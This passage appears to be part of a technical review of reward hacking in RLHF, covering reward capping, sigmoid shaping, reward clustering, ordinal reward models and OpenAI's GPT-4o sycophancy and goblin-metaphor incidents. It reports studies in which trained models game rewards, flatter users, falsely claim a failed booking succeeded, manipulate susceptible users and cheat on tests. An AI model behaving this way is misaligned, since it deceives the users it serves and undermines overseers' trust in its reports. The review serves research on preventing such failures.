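Capping each response's score removes the low-KL exploit in the table. If no response can score more than 5, one that makes up 1% of the output adds at most 0.05 to the average. The policy must therefore change a large share of its responses to gain much, which increases the KL penalty.

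The limit has to apply to each response. According to Kwa and colleagues, limiting only the average fails because once the average is near its ceiling, the policy can improve its total only by reducing its KL divergence, and rare, enormous scores keep the average high with the least divergence.

Limiting the reward can also make it a worse proxy. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its reward is clipped, the agent has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

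Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested several limits in training. They used PPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with a reward model that agreed with the preference data about 70% of the time. A simple ceiling on the score reduced reward hacking, and a lower ceiling reduced it more. Their own method subtracts the score of a response by the starting model and applies a sigmoid:

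reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − reference score)))

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that annotators would prefer the new response to the starting model's. This probability begins near 0.5, where it rises fastest, and flattens as it approaches 1.

The table gives each trained model's win rate against the starting model after one pass through the data. Another language model judged the responses, and the rates are adjusted for length. A rate of 50% would mean no change.

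| Reward used in training | Range | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | No limit | 0.1% |
| Score in standard deviations from its running mean | No limit | 0.03% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | Limits move with the scores | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | Upper limit only | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | About 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
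| Sigmoid of score minus reference score | 0 to 1 | 70.8% |

Clipping failed in a run where the limits moved, so its failure is not good evidence against fixed limits. As the policy found higher-scoring responses, the running mean rose and the permitted range rose with it, which let the reward keep climbing. The two methods that confined the reward to a fixed range did best. Averaging the weights of five reward models, with no limit on the reward, also worked, giving 60.7%.

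Fixed limits delayed reward hacking more than they prevented it. During a second pass through the data, the win rate fell for the minimum-maximum method but stayed high for the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues also found that the reward model's predicted preference tracked the judged win rate only up to about 0.8. The sigmoid still gives more reward as the predicted preference rises from 0.8 towards 1, where the score is least trustworthy, although the increases get smaller. Its main benefit was a longer period in which to stop training safely, and it did little to improve the best model found during training.

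Part of the benefit also seems specific to algorithms that, like PPO, train a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. Very large rewards make the critic unstable. GRPO has no critic, and the sigmoid helped less there. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score and to about 62% with the sigmoid. On a Qwen model, the raw score finished slightly ahead, at 84% compared with 81% for the sigmoid.

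GRPO's normalisation may contribute. Suppose four responses score 4, 5, 5 and 6 above the reference. The sigmoid compresses these scores into the range from 0.982 to 0.998, but GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which spreads them out again. The top response still gets an advantage of about +1.0, compared with +1.4 for the raw scores, even though score differences in this range mean little.

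### Limits and rounding

Limiting a score and rounding it both discard information, but they are different operations. Suppose three responses score 0.31, 0.34 and 40 above the reference, and that the 40 comes from an error in the reward model.

| Reward | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.31 | 0.34 | 40 |
| Sigmoid | 0.577 | 0.584 | 1.000 |
| Rounded to a whole number | 0 | 0 | 40 |
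| Pass mark at 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sigmoid reduces the effect of the erroneous 40 but still ranks the second response above the first, perhaps for no good reason. Rounding removes that small difference but leaves the 40 in place. A pass mark removes the small difference and also limits the effect of the 40. Viswanathan and colleagues round scores into groups and use clipping only as a baseline.

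A sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, so best-of-n selects the same response and the gold curve doesn't change. A pass mark, however, creates ties. If a quarter of the policy's responses pass and ties are broken at random, the KL divergence can't exceed log 4, or about 1.39, however large n becomes.

A signal with only two values can still be overoptimised if it does not allow ties. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with judges that picked the better of two stories without scoring them. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes supplied the gold ratings, in Elo points. The policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before choosing peaked at a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. The policy trained with a judge of the same size that answered immediately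 peaked at 961.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than the non-reasoning judges did, but policies trained with them reached lower peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The ratings depend on the gold judge, and a limited check with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

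Raychev and colleagues showed the judge each pair of stories in both orders and dropped the pair if the two verdicts disagreed, which removed some of the near-ties. But a judge with a slight, consistent bias towards an irrelevant feature picks the same story both times, and that story gets a full win even if both are equally good.

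## Reward models that score equally good answers differently

Reward models almost never give two responses exactly the same score, even when neither is better. Viswanathan and colleagues call this *oversensitivity*, and they round the scores to remedy it, so that responses of about equal quality tie.

### How GRPO enlarges small differences

Suppose GRPO samples eight equally good responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them 7.01, 7.02 and so on up to 7.08. The standard deviation is about 0.023, so the advantages run from −1.53 for the lowest score to +1.53 for the highest. Scores of 1, 2 and so on up to 8 would give the same advantages. If all eight responses had the same score, every advantage would be zero.

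If a wrong response that scores 2 replaces the top response, the wrong response gets an advantage of −2.65, and the seven good responses get between +0.36 and +0.40. The small differences among the good responses then hardly matter, because the large gap between them and the wrong response largely determines the standard deviation. Spurious score differences therefore have the most influence on prompts that the policy already answers well, where nothing else separates the responses.

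Score differences between equally good answers do more harm when they follow a pattern. For example, if a user asks who won the men's singles at Wimbledon in 2019, "Novak Djokovic" is correct, and so is a sentence adding that he beat Roger Federer in five sets. If the reward model's scores for correct answers vary haphazardly, the short answer will score higher in one group and the long one in another, and the updates will mostly cancel out. If it consistently scores longer answers slightly higher, every group pushes the policy towards length, and the policy gradually learns to write a paragraph even when the user only wanted a name.

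Real reward models have consistent preferences of this kind. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They also found preferences for the styles of particular language models and for answers in particular positions. Adjusting a reward model's internal activations can reduce some of the simpler biases, such as length, but the paper lists sycophancy and model style among those that resist simple correction.

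### Discriminative ability and specificity

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on pairs of responses in which one is better. A test made only of such pairs can't detect oversensitivity, so Viswanathan and colleagues use two measures. *Discriminative ability* is the probability that the reward model scores the better of two responses higher. *Specificity* is the probability that it gives two equally good responses the same score, and oversensitivity is the probability that it gives them different scores.

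If a test includes equal pairs and counts a tie as the correct verdict on them, accuracy is a weighted average of the two:

accuracy = share of unequal pairs × discriminative ability + share of equal pairs × specificity

If 30% of the pairs contain equally good answers, a reward model that ranks every unequal pair correctly but never produces a tie is 70% accurate.

Since continuous scores almost never tie exactly, Viswanathan and colleagues count two scores as different only if they are more than a tolerance ε apart. Raising ε improves specificity but also turns some real differences into ties.

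### What a well-placed pass mark gains

The trade-off is easiest to calculate in a simple model where every response is either good (quality 1) or bad (quality 0). The reward model's score is the quality plus a random error, which is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5. Good responses then score between 0.5 and 1.5 and bad ones between −0.5 and 0.5, so every good response beats every bad one. With tolerance ε,

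discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

Both formulas come from the difference between two independent errors, which lies between −1 and 1 and is most often near zero. The scores of two equally good responses differ by more than ε with probability (1 − ε)², so the specificity is 1 − (1 − ε)². A good response outscores a bad one by 1 plus the difference in their errors, and this total is at most ε with probability ε²/2.

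With no tolerance, discriminative ability is 1 and specificity is 0, so their average is 0.5. The highest average is 5/6, at a tolerance of 2/3, where discriminative ability is 7/9 and specificity is 8/9. A pass mark of 0.5 does better than any tolerance because it passes every good response and fails every bad one, so both measures equal 1.

This result is compatible with Skalse and colleagues' theorem on simplified rewards, because the ideal pass mark reproduces the true reward exactly when quality has only two levels. Other pass marks can give equally good responses different rewards. At 0.6, one good response in ten fails, and two good responses get different rewards 18% of the time. At 1, half the good responses fail.

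If the errors are normally distributed instead, good and bad scores overlap and no pass mark is perfect. Let ρ be the gap between good and bad responses divided by the standard deviation of the error, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A pass mark halfway between the two levels gives

discriminative ability = Φ(ρ/2)²

specificity = 1 − 2Φ(ρ/2)Φ(−ρ/2)

When the gap is twice the error's standard deviation, these are 0.71 and 0.73, an average of 0.72. The raw score averages 0.68 at its best tolerance. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the halfway mark has the higher average at every noise level and every tolerance below 1. At some noise levels, its average is only about 0.01 above the raw score's at the best tolerance, and the difference shrinks towards zero as the reward model approaches perfection.

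However, the average is a weak guide to training. In the same example, the raw score with no tolerance ranks a good response above a bad one 92% of the time, while the pass mark does so only 71% of the time, mostly because it creates ties. A reward that gave every response the same score would teach a policy nothing, but its specificity of 1 and discriminative ability of 0 would average 0.5, which is higher than the raw score's 0.46.

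### Reward clustering, step by step

Outside this model, nobody knows how many levels of quality the responses to a prompt have, or which scores separate them. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate the levels from the reward model's own uncertainty. Their algorithm, *reward clustering*, works on the group of responses sampled for one prompt and needs no further training.

1. The algorithm scores each response four times with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units on each pass. The standard deviation of the four scores estimates how uncertain the reward model is.
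2. For each pair of responses, it treats the two scores as normally distributed and calculates the probability that they are within a chosen distance Δ of each other.
3. It starts with every response in its own group and merges groups step by step. Two groups may merge only if every pair of responses in the combined group has a probability above a chosen level p* of being within Δ.
4. It ranks the groups by their average score and gives each response the rank of its group as its reward.

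In an invented example, four responses each have an uncertainty of 0.2, with Δ = 0.5 and p* = 60%. The responses that score 7.0 and 7.3 have a 76% chance of being within 0.5 of each other, so they merge. The response that scores 7.7 has a 64% chance of being within 0.5 of the 7.3 response but only a 24% chance of being within 0.5 of the 7.0 response, so it stays separate.

| Score | Rank after clustering | GRPO advantage from the score | GRPO advantage from the rank |
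|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1 | −1.72 | −1.41 |
| 7.0 | 2 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 7.3 | 2 | +0.55 | 0 |
| 7.7 | 3 | +0.77 | +1.41 |

Clustering has removed the difference between 7.0 and 7.3 but nearly doubled the advantage of the top response, because ranks discard the size of the gaps. The 0.4 between 7.3 and 7.7 now counts as much as the 4.0 between 3.0 and 7.0. This may help the policy learn if the top response is really better, but if it differs from the others only by a compliment, clustering has increased the reward for the compliment.

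The result also depends on Δ and p*, which Viswanathan and colleagues chose for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts. Because reward models use different scales, Δ ranged from 0.08 to 10. The extra passes through the reward model slowed training by about 15%.

### Prompts with several right answers

Viswanathan and colleagues tested clustering on the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. A prompt in a set like this might ask for a colour of the rainbow, so "red" and "green" are equally right and "pink" is wrong. The researchers rescaled the scores for each prompt and used a tolerance of a tenth of the spread. All figures are percentages.

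| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 42.4 | 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 45.2 | 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 82.6 | 41.4 | 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 85.4 | 35.4 | 56.0 |

In more than half of the equal pairs, the raw scores differed by more than the tolerance. Some of those differences may have been legitimate, because the test treats all wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad, even though "pink" is arguably a better wrong answer than "Tuesday".

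Clustering raised the average of the two measures for every reward model, with gains ranging from 1.5 points for Skywork V2 to 11.4 for GRM. Viswanathan and colleagues call the losses in discriminative ability modest, which is fair for the two Skywork models, but GRM lost 14 points.

Clustering did more harm on the benchmark's own accuracy measure, which counts a prompt as correct only if every right answer scores above every wrong one. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM, and it also fell sharply for the other two models. So on many prompts, clustering gave at least one right answer a score equal to or below that of a wrong one.

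Using the median of each set of scores as the pass mark lowered discriminative ability to between 66% and 68%. This is unsurprising, because a median accepts about half the responses regardless of how many are right. Averaging the scores from several dropout passes didn't help either, so the benefit came from the grouping.

The contribution of the uncertainty estimates is less clear. Viswanathan and colleagues did not compare their method with the simpler rule of merging any scores less than a fixed distance apart, and varying the number of dropout passes between 3 and 12 made almost no difference. In that dropout test, Skywork V1 averaged only 70.9 with the usual four passes, barely above the raw score's 70.8, whereas it averaged 74.9 in the main results. The two tests presumably used different settings, in which case the size of the benefit depends heavily on those settings.

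### Hedging as a planted preference

Viswanathan and colleagues built a spurious preference into reward models to see how a policy would respond to it. Their prompts contained instructions that a program could check. Most of the training comparisons paired a response that followed the instructions with one that did not. The rest paired two equally correct responses, one confident and one hedged with words such as "possibly" and "maybe", and marked the hedged one as better. These spurious comparisons made up 10% of the data for one reward model and 20% for another.

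Policies trained on the raw scores followed instructions better at first and then got worse. With 20% spurious comparisons, they used more and more hedging words at the expense of the task. One prompt was a riddle about a place that is easy to get into but hard to get out of. Early in training, the policy answered that it was most likely a casino, and by step 112 it was adding "possibly" to almost every clause. With clustered rewards, the policy settled on a casino and stopped changing, although a little hedging remained.

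With 10% spurious comparisons, the policy trained on raw scores still declined, but less severely. Clipping extreme scores worked well at that level but failed badly at 20%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that when the spurious preference is strong, clipping can remove part of the reward for doing the task and leave the reward for hedging.

Three runs per condition show that clustering can remove a small preference while keeping a large one. The experiment was well suited to this because the task dominated the data. Clustering does not separate spurious differences from real ones, so a bias that moves scores by much more than Δ would still produce a difference in rank, and a real quality difference smaller than Δ would probably disappear. The paper mentions a preference for goblin references as a harmful one in practice, and whether clustering would remove it depends on how much a goblin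 reference changes the score.

### Twenty-four training comparisons

The broadest test used the four reward models without a planted preference. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on a mixture of mathematics, instruction-following and ordinary chat prompts, running each condition three times. They compared raw and clustered rewards for each reward model at two strengths of KL penalty and on three benchmarks, which makes 24 comparisons. They report that clustering significantly improved performance in ten comparisons and made no significant difference in the other fourteen.

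The scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, show how varied these results were. The model scored 47.2 before training.

| Reward model | Low KL penalty, raw | Low KL penalty, clustered | High KL penalty, raw | High KL penalty, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
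| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

The claim of no regressions is hard to accept for Skywork V2 with the high KL penalty, where the average fell from 51.6 to 33.4. The standard deviation of the clustered runs was 28.3, which would fit two runs near 50 and one near zero. Viswanathan and colleagues report that one run did fail, because the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the actual question. That failure widened the spread so much that the fall in the average does not count as significant.

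The authors point out that the same failure also affected training on raw scores. Training on ArmoRM's raw scores gave averages of 19.1 and 20.8 with standard deviations of 27.0 and 16.8, which suggests that several of those runs failed. Clustering may well make such failures rarer, but three runs per condition are too few to estimate how often they happen.

Clustering helped most with the reward models that had done the most damage. ArmoRM's raw scores made the policy far worse at mathematics, and clustering recovered much of the loss, but the policy still ended below its starting point. With Skywork V1, which was already a useful reward model, clustering added 1.6 points at the low penalty and 0.7 at the high one. The average MATH score fell twice, both times with Skywork V2, whose measures had also improved least.

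All of these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and one algorithm. Only GRPO and similar methods divide by the standard deviation, which makes small differences matter so much, so the benefit may be smaller with other algorithms. The three benchmarks have answers that a program can check. Half the training prompts were ordinary chat requests, where trainers most need a reward model, but the comparisons do not measure how well the trained policy answers them.

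### When variance helps learning

There is a good reason to want a reward model that separates responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when the rewards of the policy's likely responses are close together. For the average true reward to rise by a given amount, the time required is at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

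The variance here is the variance in reward across the starting policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. If it falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows tenfold. Low variance makes the gradient small, and Razin and colleagues show that the gradient also can't grow quickly during training.

A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one. Suppose a policy nearly always gives one of two responses, a good one and a mediocre one, and very rarely gives one of a thousand terrible ones. One reward model ranks every response correctly but scores the good response only 0.001 above the mediocre one. Another separates those two by a full point but gets the order of all the terrible ones wrong. The second model has low accuracy over all pairs, but it trains the policy much faster because the policy hardly ever produces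 the responses it ranks wrongly.

The proof covers the plain training objective, which does not include GRPO's division by the standard deviation. This division enlarges a difference of 0.001 whether it is real or spurious, so low variance should be less of a problem for GRPO. Even so, Razin and colleagues report that experiments with standard training algorithms on models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some of them, a proxy with higher variance trained a better policy than the true reward did.

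Viswanathan and colleagues argue that clustering need not slow learning, even though it reduces variance by creating ties, because the source of the variance matters. In their simple model of good and bad responses, random error contributes a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, whatever the policy does, while the real difference in quality contributes p(1 − p), where p is the share of good responses.

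| Share of good responses | Variance from quality | Variance from error | Share of variance that reflects quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.083 | 75% |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.083 | 36% |
| 100% | 0 | 0.083 | 0% |

When every response is good, the raw reward still varies, but a policy can learn nothing useful from that variation. A perfect pass mark removes only the variance caused by error, so it slows learning only when there is nothing left to learn. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' theorem, which gives a minimum time for improvement but does not imply that any added variance will help.

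In practice, clustering is imperfect and also removes some variance that reflects quality, as GRM's lower discriminative ability shows. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that this could slow learning and lower a policy's best performance. Clustering still seems to have been worthwhile for GRM, because its clustered rewards produced better policies on MATH than its raw scores did at both penalties, though by only half a point at the higher one.

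### Win-or-lose rewards for a companion chatbot

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence on coarser rewards. They trained a 32-billion-parameter companion chatbot to respond with empathy. One of their reward models, a fine-tuned version of the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM, picked the preferred response in 98% of test pairs. When they trained a policy on this model's raw score, the responses quickly grew to the maximum length allowed. The preferred responses in the reward model's training data were usually longer, and it had learned to overvalue length.

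For the reward, they then replaced the raw score with the reward model's estimate of the probability that a response was better than a fixed reference answer. This delayed the runaway growth in length from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Replacing the probability with a simple win or loss delayed reward hacking further and gave better results, which they show in a graph without giving figures.

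Their explanation is that people naturally judge which of two answers is better and rarely assign calibrated probabilities. Another likely reason is that a win-or-lose reward doesn't increase with extra length once a response beats the reference. But length can still decide whether the response wins, which may be why the coarser reward only delayed the problem. Clustering has the same weakness if a bias is large enough to separate groups.

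The same project also produced a pass/fail reward from a model that judged whether a reply read as if a person or a machine had written it. When the model saw only the reply, it was right on 90.8% of test cases, but policies trained with it learned to write natural-sounding replies that ignored the logic of the conversation. Limiting the reward to two values did not make up for the missing context. A version that also read the conversation was right on 89.5% of test cases and did much worse on a set of deliberately difficult examples, but it was the only one of the two that Zhang and colleagues could use for training.

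### Teaching reward models about ties

All of these methods coarsen the score after the reward model has learned it. Developers can instead train the reward model on data that marks some responses as about equal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each comparison has a winner and a loser, so developers often discard ties or force annotators to choose. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* proposes keeping ties and judgements such as "slightly better", and proves that finer feedback lowers a measure of how easily a reward model can fit random noise.

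*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapts ordinal regression, a standard statistical method, to such labels. The reward model still gives each response a score, but thresholds divide the possible differences between two scores into grades, from "significantly worse" through "about equal" to "significantly better". The model learns the thresholds together with the scores, whereas in earlier methods developers chose by hand how far apart the scores for each grade should be.

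With only three grades and thresholds at −1 and +1, the formula for "about equal" is

P(about equal) = σ(1 − d) − σ(−1 − d)

where d is the difference in scores and σ is the sigmoid function. If the scores are the same, the predicted chance that an annotator calls the responses about equal is 46%. If they differ by 3, it is 10%. A tie in the data therefore trains the reward model to bring the two scores closer together.

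Afsharrad and colleagues report that their reward models predict the strength of a preference to within one grade about 85% of the time, and match or outperform earlier methods on several benchmarks.

These ordinal reward models apply thresholds to the difference between two scores when they predict a label, but the scores themselves remain continuous. They therefore differ from reward models with rounded scores, although Viswanathan and colleagues describe the two as structurally identical. If a trainer passes the continuous scores straight to GRPO, two equally good responses will still almost never tie. Even if the new training brought their scores closer together, GRPO would enlarge the remaining differences again.

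To benefit from what an ordinal reward model has learned about ties, a trainer would also need to apply its thresholds while training the policy, for example by giving two responses the same reward when "about equal" is the most likely label. Finer human labels would then help decide where rewards should be coarse. Reward clustering currently has to infer this from dropout and 13 handwritten prompts.

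## Two ChatGPT incidents: user votes and goblin metaphors

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A year later, the company explained why its newer models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI traced both problems at least partly to rewards it had used in training. The main evidence is OpenAI's own accounts, which omit most of the technical detail.

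### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

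The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and does not say how the rewards were weighted.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and the vote reward scores the flattering one 0.6 higher. If the trainer adds the vote reward with a weight of 0.5, the frank answer's lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1. At any weight above two thirds, the flattering answer wins. Several changes could each leave the frank answer ahead but together put the flattering one ahead, which would fit OpenAI's observation that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

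It isn't clear how new the vote reward was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published earlier the same week, says the company already used votes to shape its models and that this update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### Why the tests looked good

Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and how much people used the model. On these measures, users seemed to like the new model.

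The A/B test results could not provide an independent check. If training makes a model better at getting a thumbs-up, a test that counts thumbs-up votes will show an improvement whether the answers became more useful or only more flattering. Gao and colleagues could see their policies getting worse because they kept the gold reward out of training. The A/B test had no such separate measure, since side-by-side preferences and usage can also favor answers that please users at the time.

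OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good, but none of those it used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had reacted positively, and later called that decision wrong.

### What one vote cannot separate

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about a plan to spend their savings on a food truck, and the plan leaves out the cost of permits. The table shows three possible answers and the votes they might get.

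| Answer | Agreeable | Correct | Good for the user later | Likely vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the plan | Yes | No | No | Up |
| Praises the idea and points out the missing cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up |
| Says bluntly that the plan will lose money without the missing cost | No | Yes | Yes | Down |

The first two answers get the same vote and the third gets a worse one, so in this example the votes track only whether the answer was agreeable. The user also votes before opening the truck, and may never connect a later loss with the advice.

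One response is to collect more kinds of feedback. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single positive reaction. A developer can then see which behaviour is causing a suspicious rise in reward and penalise it separately.

### Training chatbots on user reactions

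Researchers at Meta have published much more detailed measurements than OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can give to the Meta AI chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict how likely a message is to get one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot, varying the weight on this prediction while keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety the same. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

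| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

If Han and colleagues had judged the A/B test by Love reactions alone, they would have chosen the third version, the only one with visible reward hacking. That version ended conversations unnecessarily and repeatedly said goodbye when a user typed gibberish. In the reward model's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a Love reaction, because people tend to leave one when a conversation ends. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

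The votes were coarse, since each user either left a heart or didn't, but the policy was trained on a finer reward, a continuous probability. OpenAI does not explain how it turned votes into a reward for GPT-4o, though it would also have needed a way to score new responses that had no votes.

Developers of character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger later found similar problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it after the final answer, so a model trained to predict votes scores long answers higher than clarifying questions. Predicted votes also depended heavily on the user's mood earlier in the conversation. The developers judged these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank responses when selecting examples for further training.

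Before the GPT-4o incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model trained on user votes could learn worse habits than flattery. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. In one task, a booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The simulated users tended to vote against responses that admitted the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

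In another task, simulated users asked for support in harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from cues in the conversation and encourage them, while it behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests of sycophancy often showed no increase, so adding such a test to OpenAI's launch process might not catch every problem of this kind. Because the users were simulated and Williams and colleagues chose tasks where they expected manipulation to be rewarded, the experiments don't show how common it would be in a real product.

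### The goblin metaphors

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the habit to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. After that release, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% and use of "gremlin" rose 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes one phrase that users reported: "because ovens are filthy little goblins."

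The goblin mentions were concentrated among people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere. The prompt probably explains part of that difference.

OpenAI then audited the rewards by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs containing those words higher on average.

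That figure gives the direction of the difference but not its size. The comparison also does not separate creature words from general playfulness, which the reward was meant to encourage. An answer that mentioned a goblin may have been more playful in other ways too. OpenAI is confident that it gave "particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", but does not say how large the rewards were or who or what assigned them. Mother Jones attributes the ratings to human evaluators, whom OpenAI's account does not mention.

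### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses written without that prompt. For example, if 1% of Nerdy responses and 0.01% of other responses mention goblins, and training triples both rates, they become 3% and 0.03%.

Such a rise is plausible because the same weights produce both sorts of response, and the system prompt is only extra text at the start of the input. An update that makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt can also make it more likely after other prompts. To keep the habit within one personality, the model would have to learn to use the word there and avoid it elsewhere, which a reward applied only under Nerdy does not train it to do. The manipulative model in Williams and colleagues' experiment did learn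 such a distinction, probably because its training also included users who voted against the harmful behaviour.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that can carry a habit from one model to the next. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the policy mentions goblins more often. Developers then use some of its outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. This makes mentions of goblins even more likely, even if nobody rewards them at that stage.

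OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI knew the cause, and the company found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the model's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant.

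This sequence fits the proposed loop but does not prove it. OpenAI does not report training a version of GPT-5.5 without the creature examples, a comparison that would show how much the fine-tuning data contributed.

Other experiments support the claim that rewarded behaviour can spread. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) followed two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini through reinforcement learning on programming problems. The version trained with a weak grader learned to cheat on the tests and became more deceptive about its use of tools. The version trained with a strong grader did not cheat, and it became less deceptive about its use of tools.

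*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) isolated the effect of a judge's slight preference. Small models wrote lists of numbers or made-up words, and a judge that had been made to prefer one animal scored the lists, which never named the animal. After 80 GRPO updates, the models' own preferences had moved measurably towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 valid settings. The effect disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the difference between the scores of judges with different favourite animals.

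Most of these shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative odds of two animal names by about 7%, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. Still, their result shows that a preference too slight to notice in individual scores can accumulate during training.

*CharacterFlywheel* removed all emojis from the text that the reward model read, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The paper attributes this to the policy imitating emojis in earlier turns of the training conversations. The reward model might also have favoured a cheerful style that tends to come with emojis.

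### Were these errors of granularity?

The two incidents can be interpreted as opposite problems of granularity, although OpenAI does not blame granularity for either. The user votes seem too coarse because flattery and good advice could both get a thumbs-up. If the Nerdy reward scored equally good answers differently because one contained a creature word, it was oversensitive, and in that sense too fine. OpenAI does not say whether that reward was pass/fail or had many levels.

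A simpler explanation is that both rewards favoured the wrong thing. Changing the number of possible scores might not have helped. If users gave flattering answers five stars and frank ones four, training on a five-star scale would still favour flattery. And if a pass/fail judge passed 60% of playful answers with goblins and 50% of those without, training would still favour goblins.

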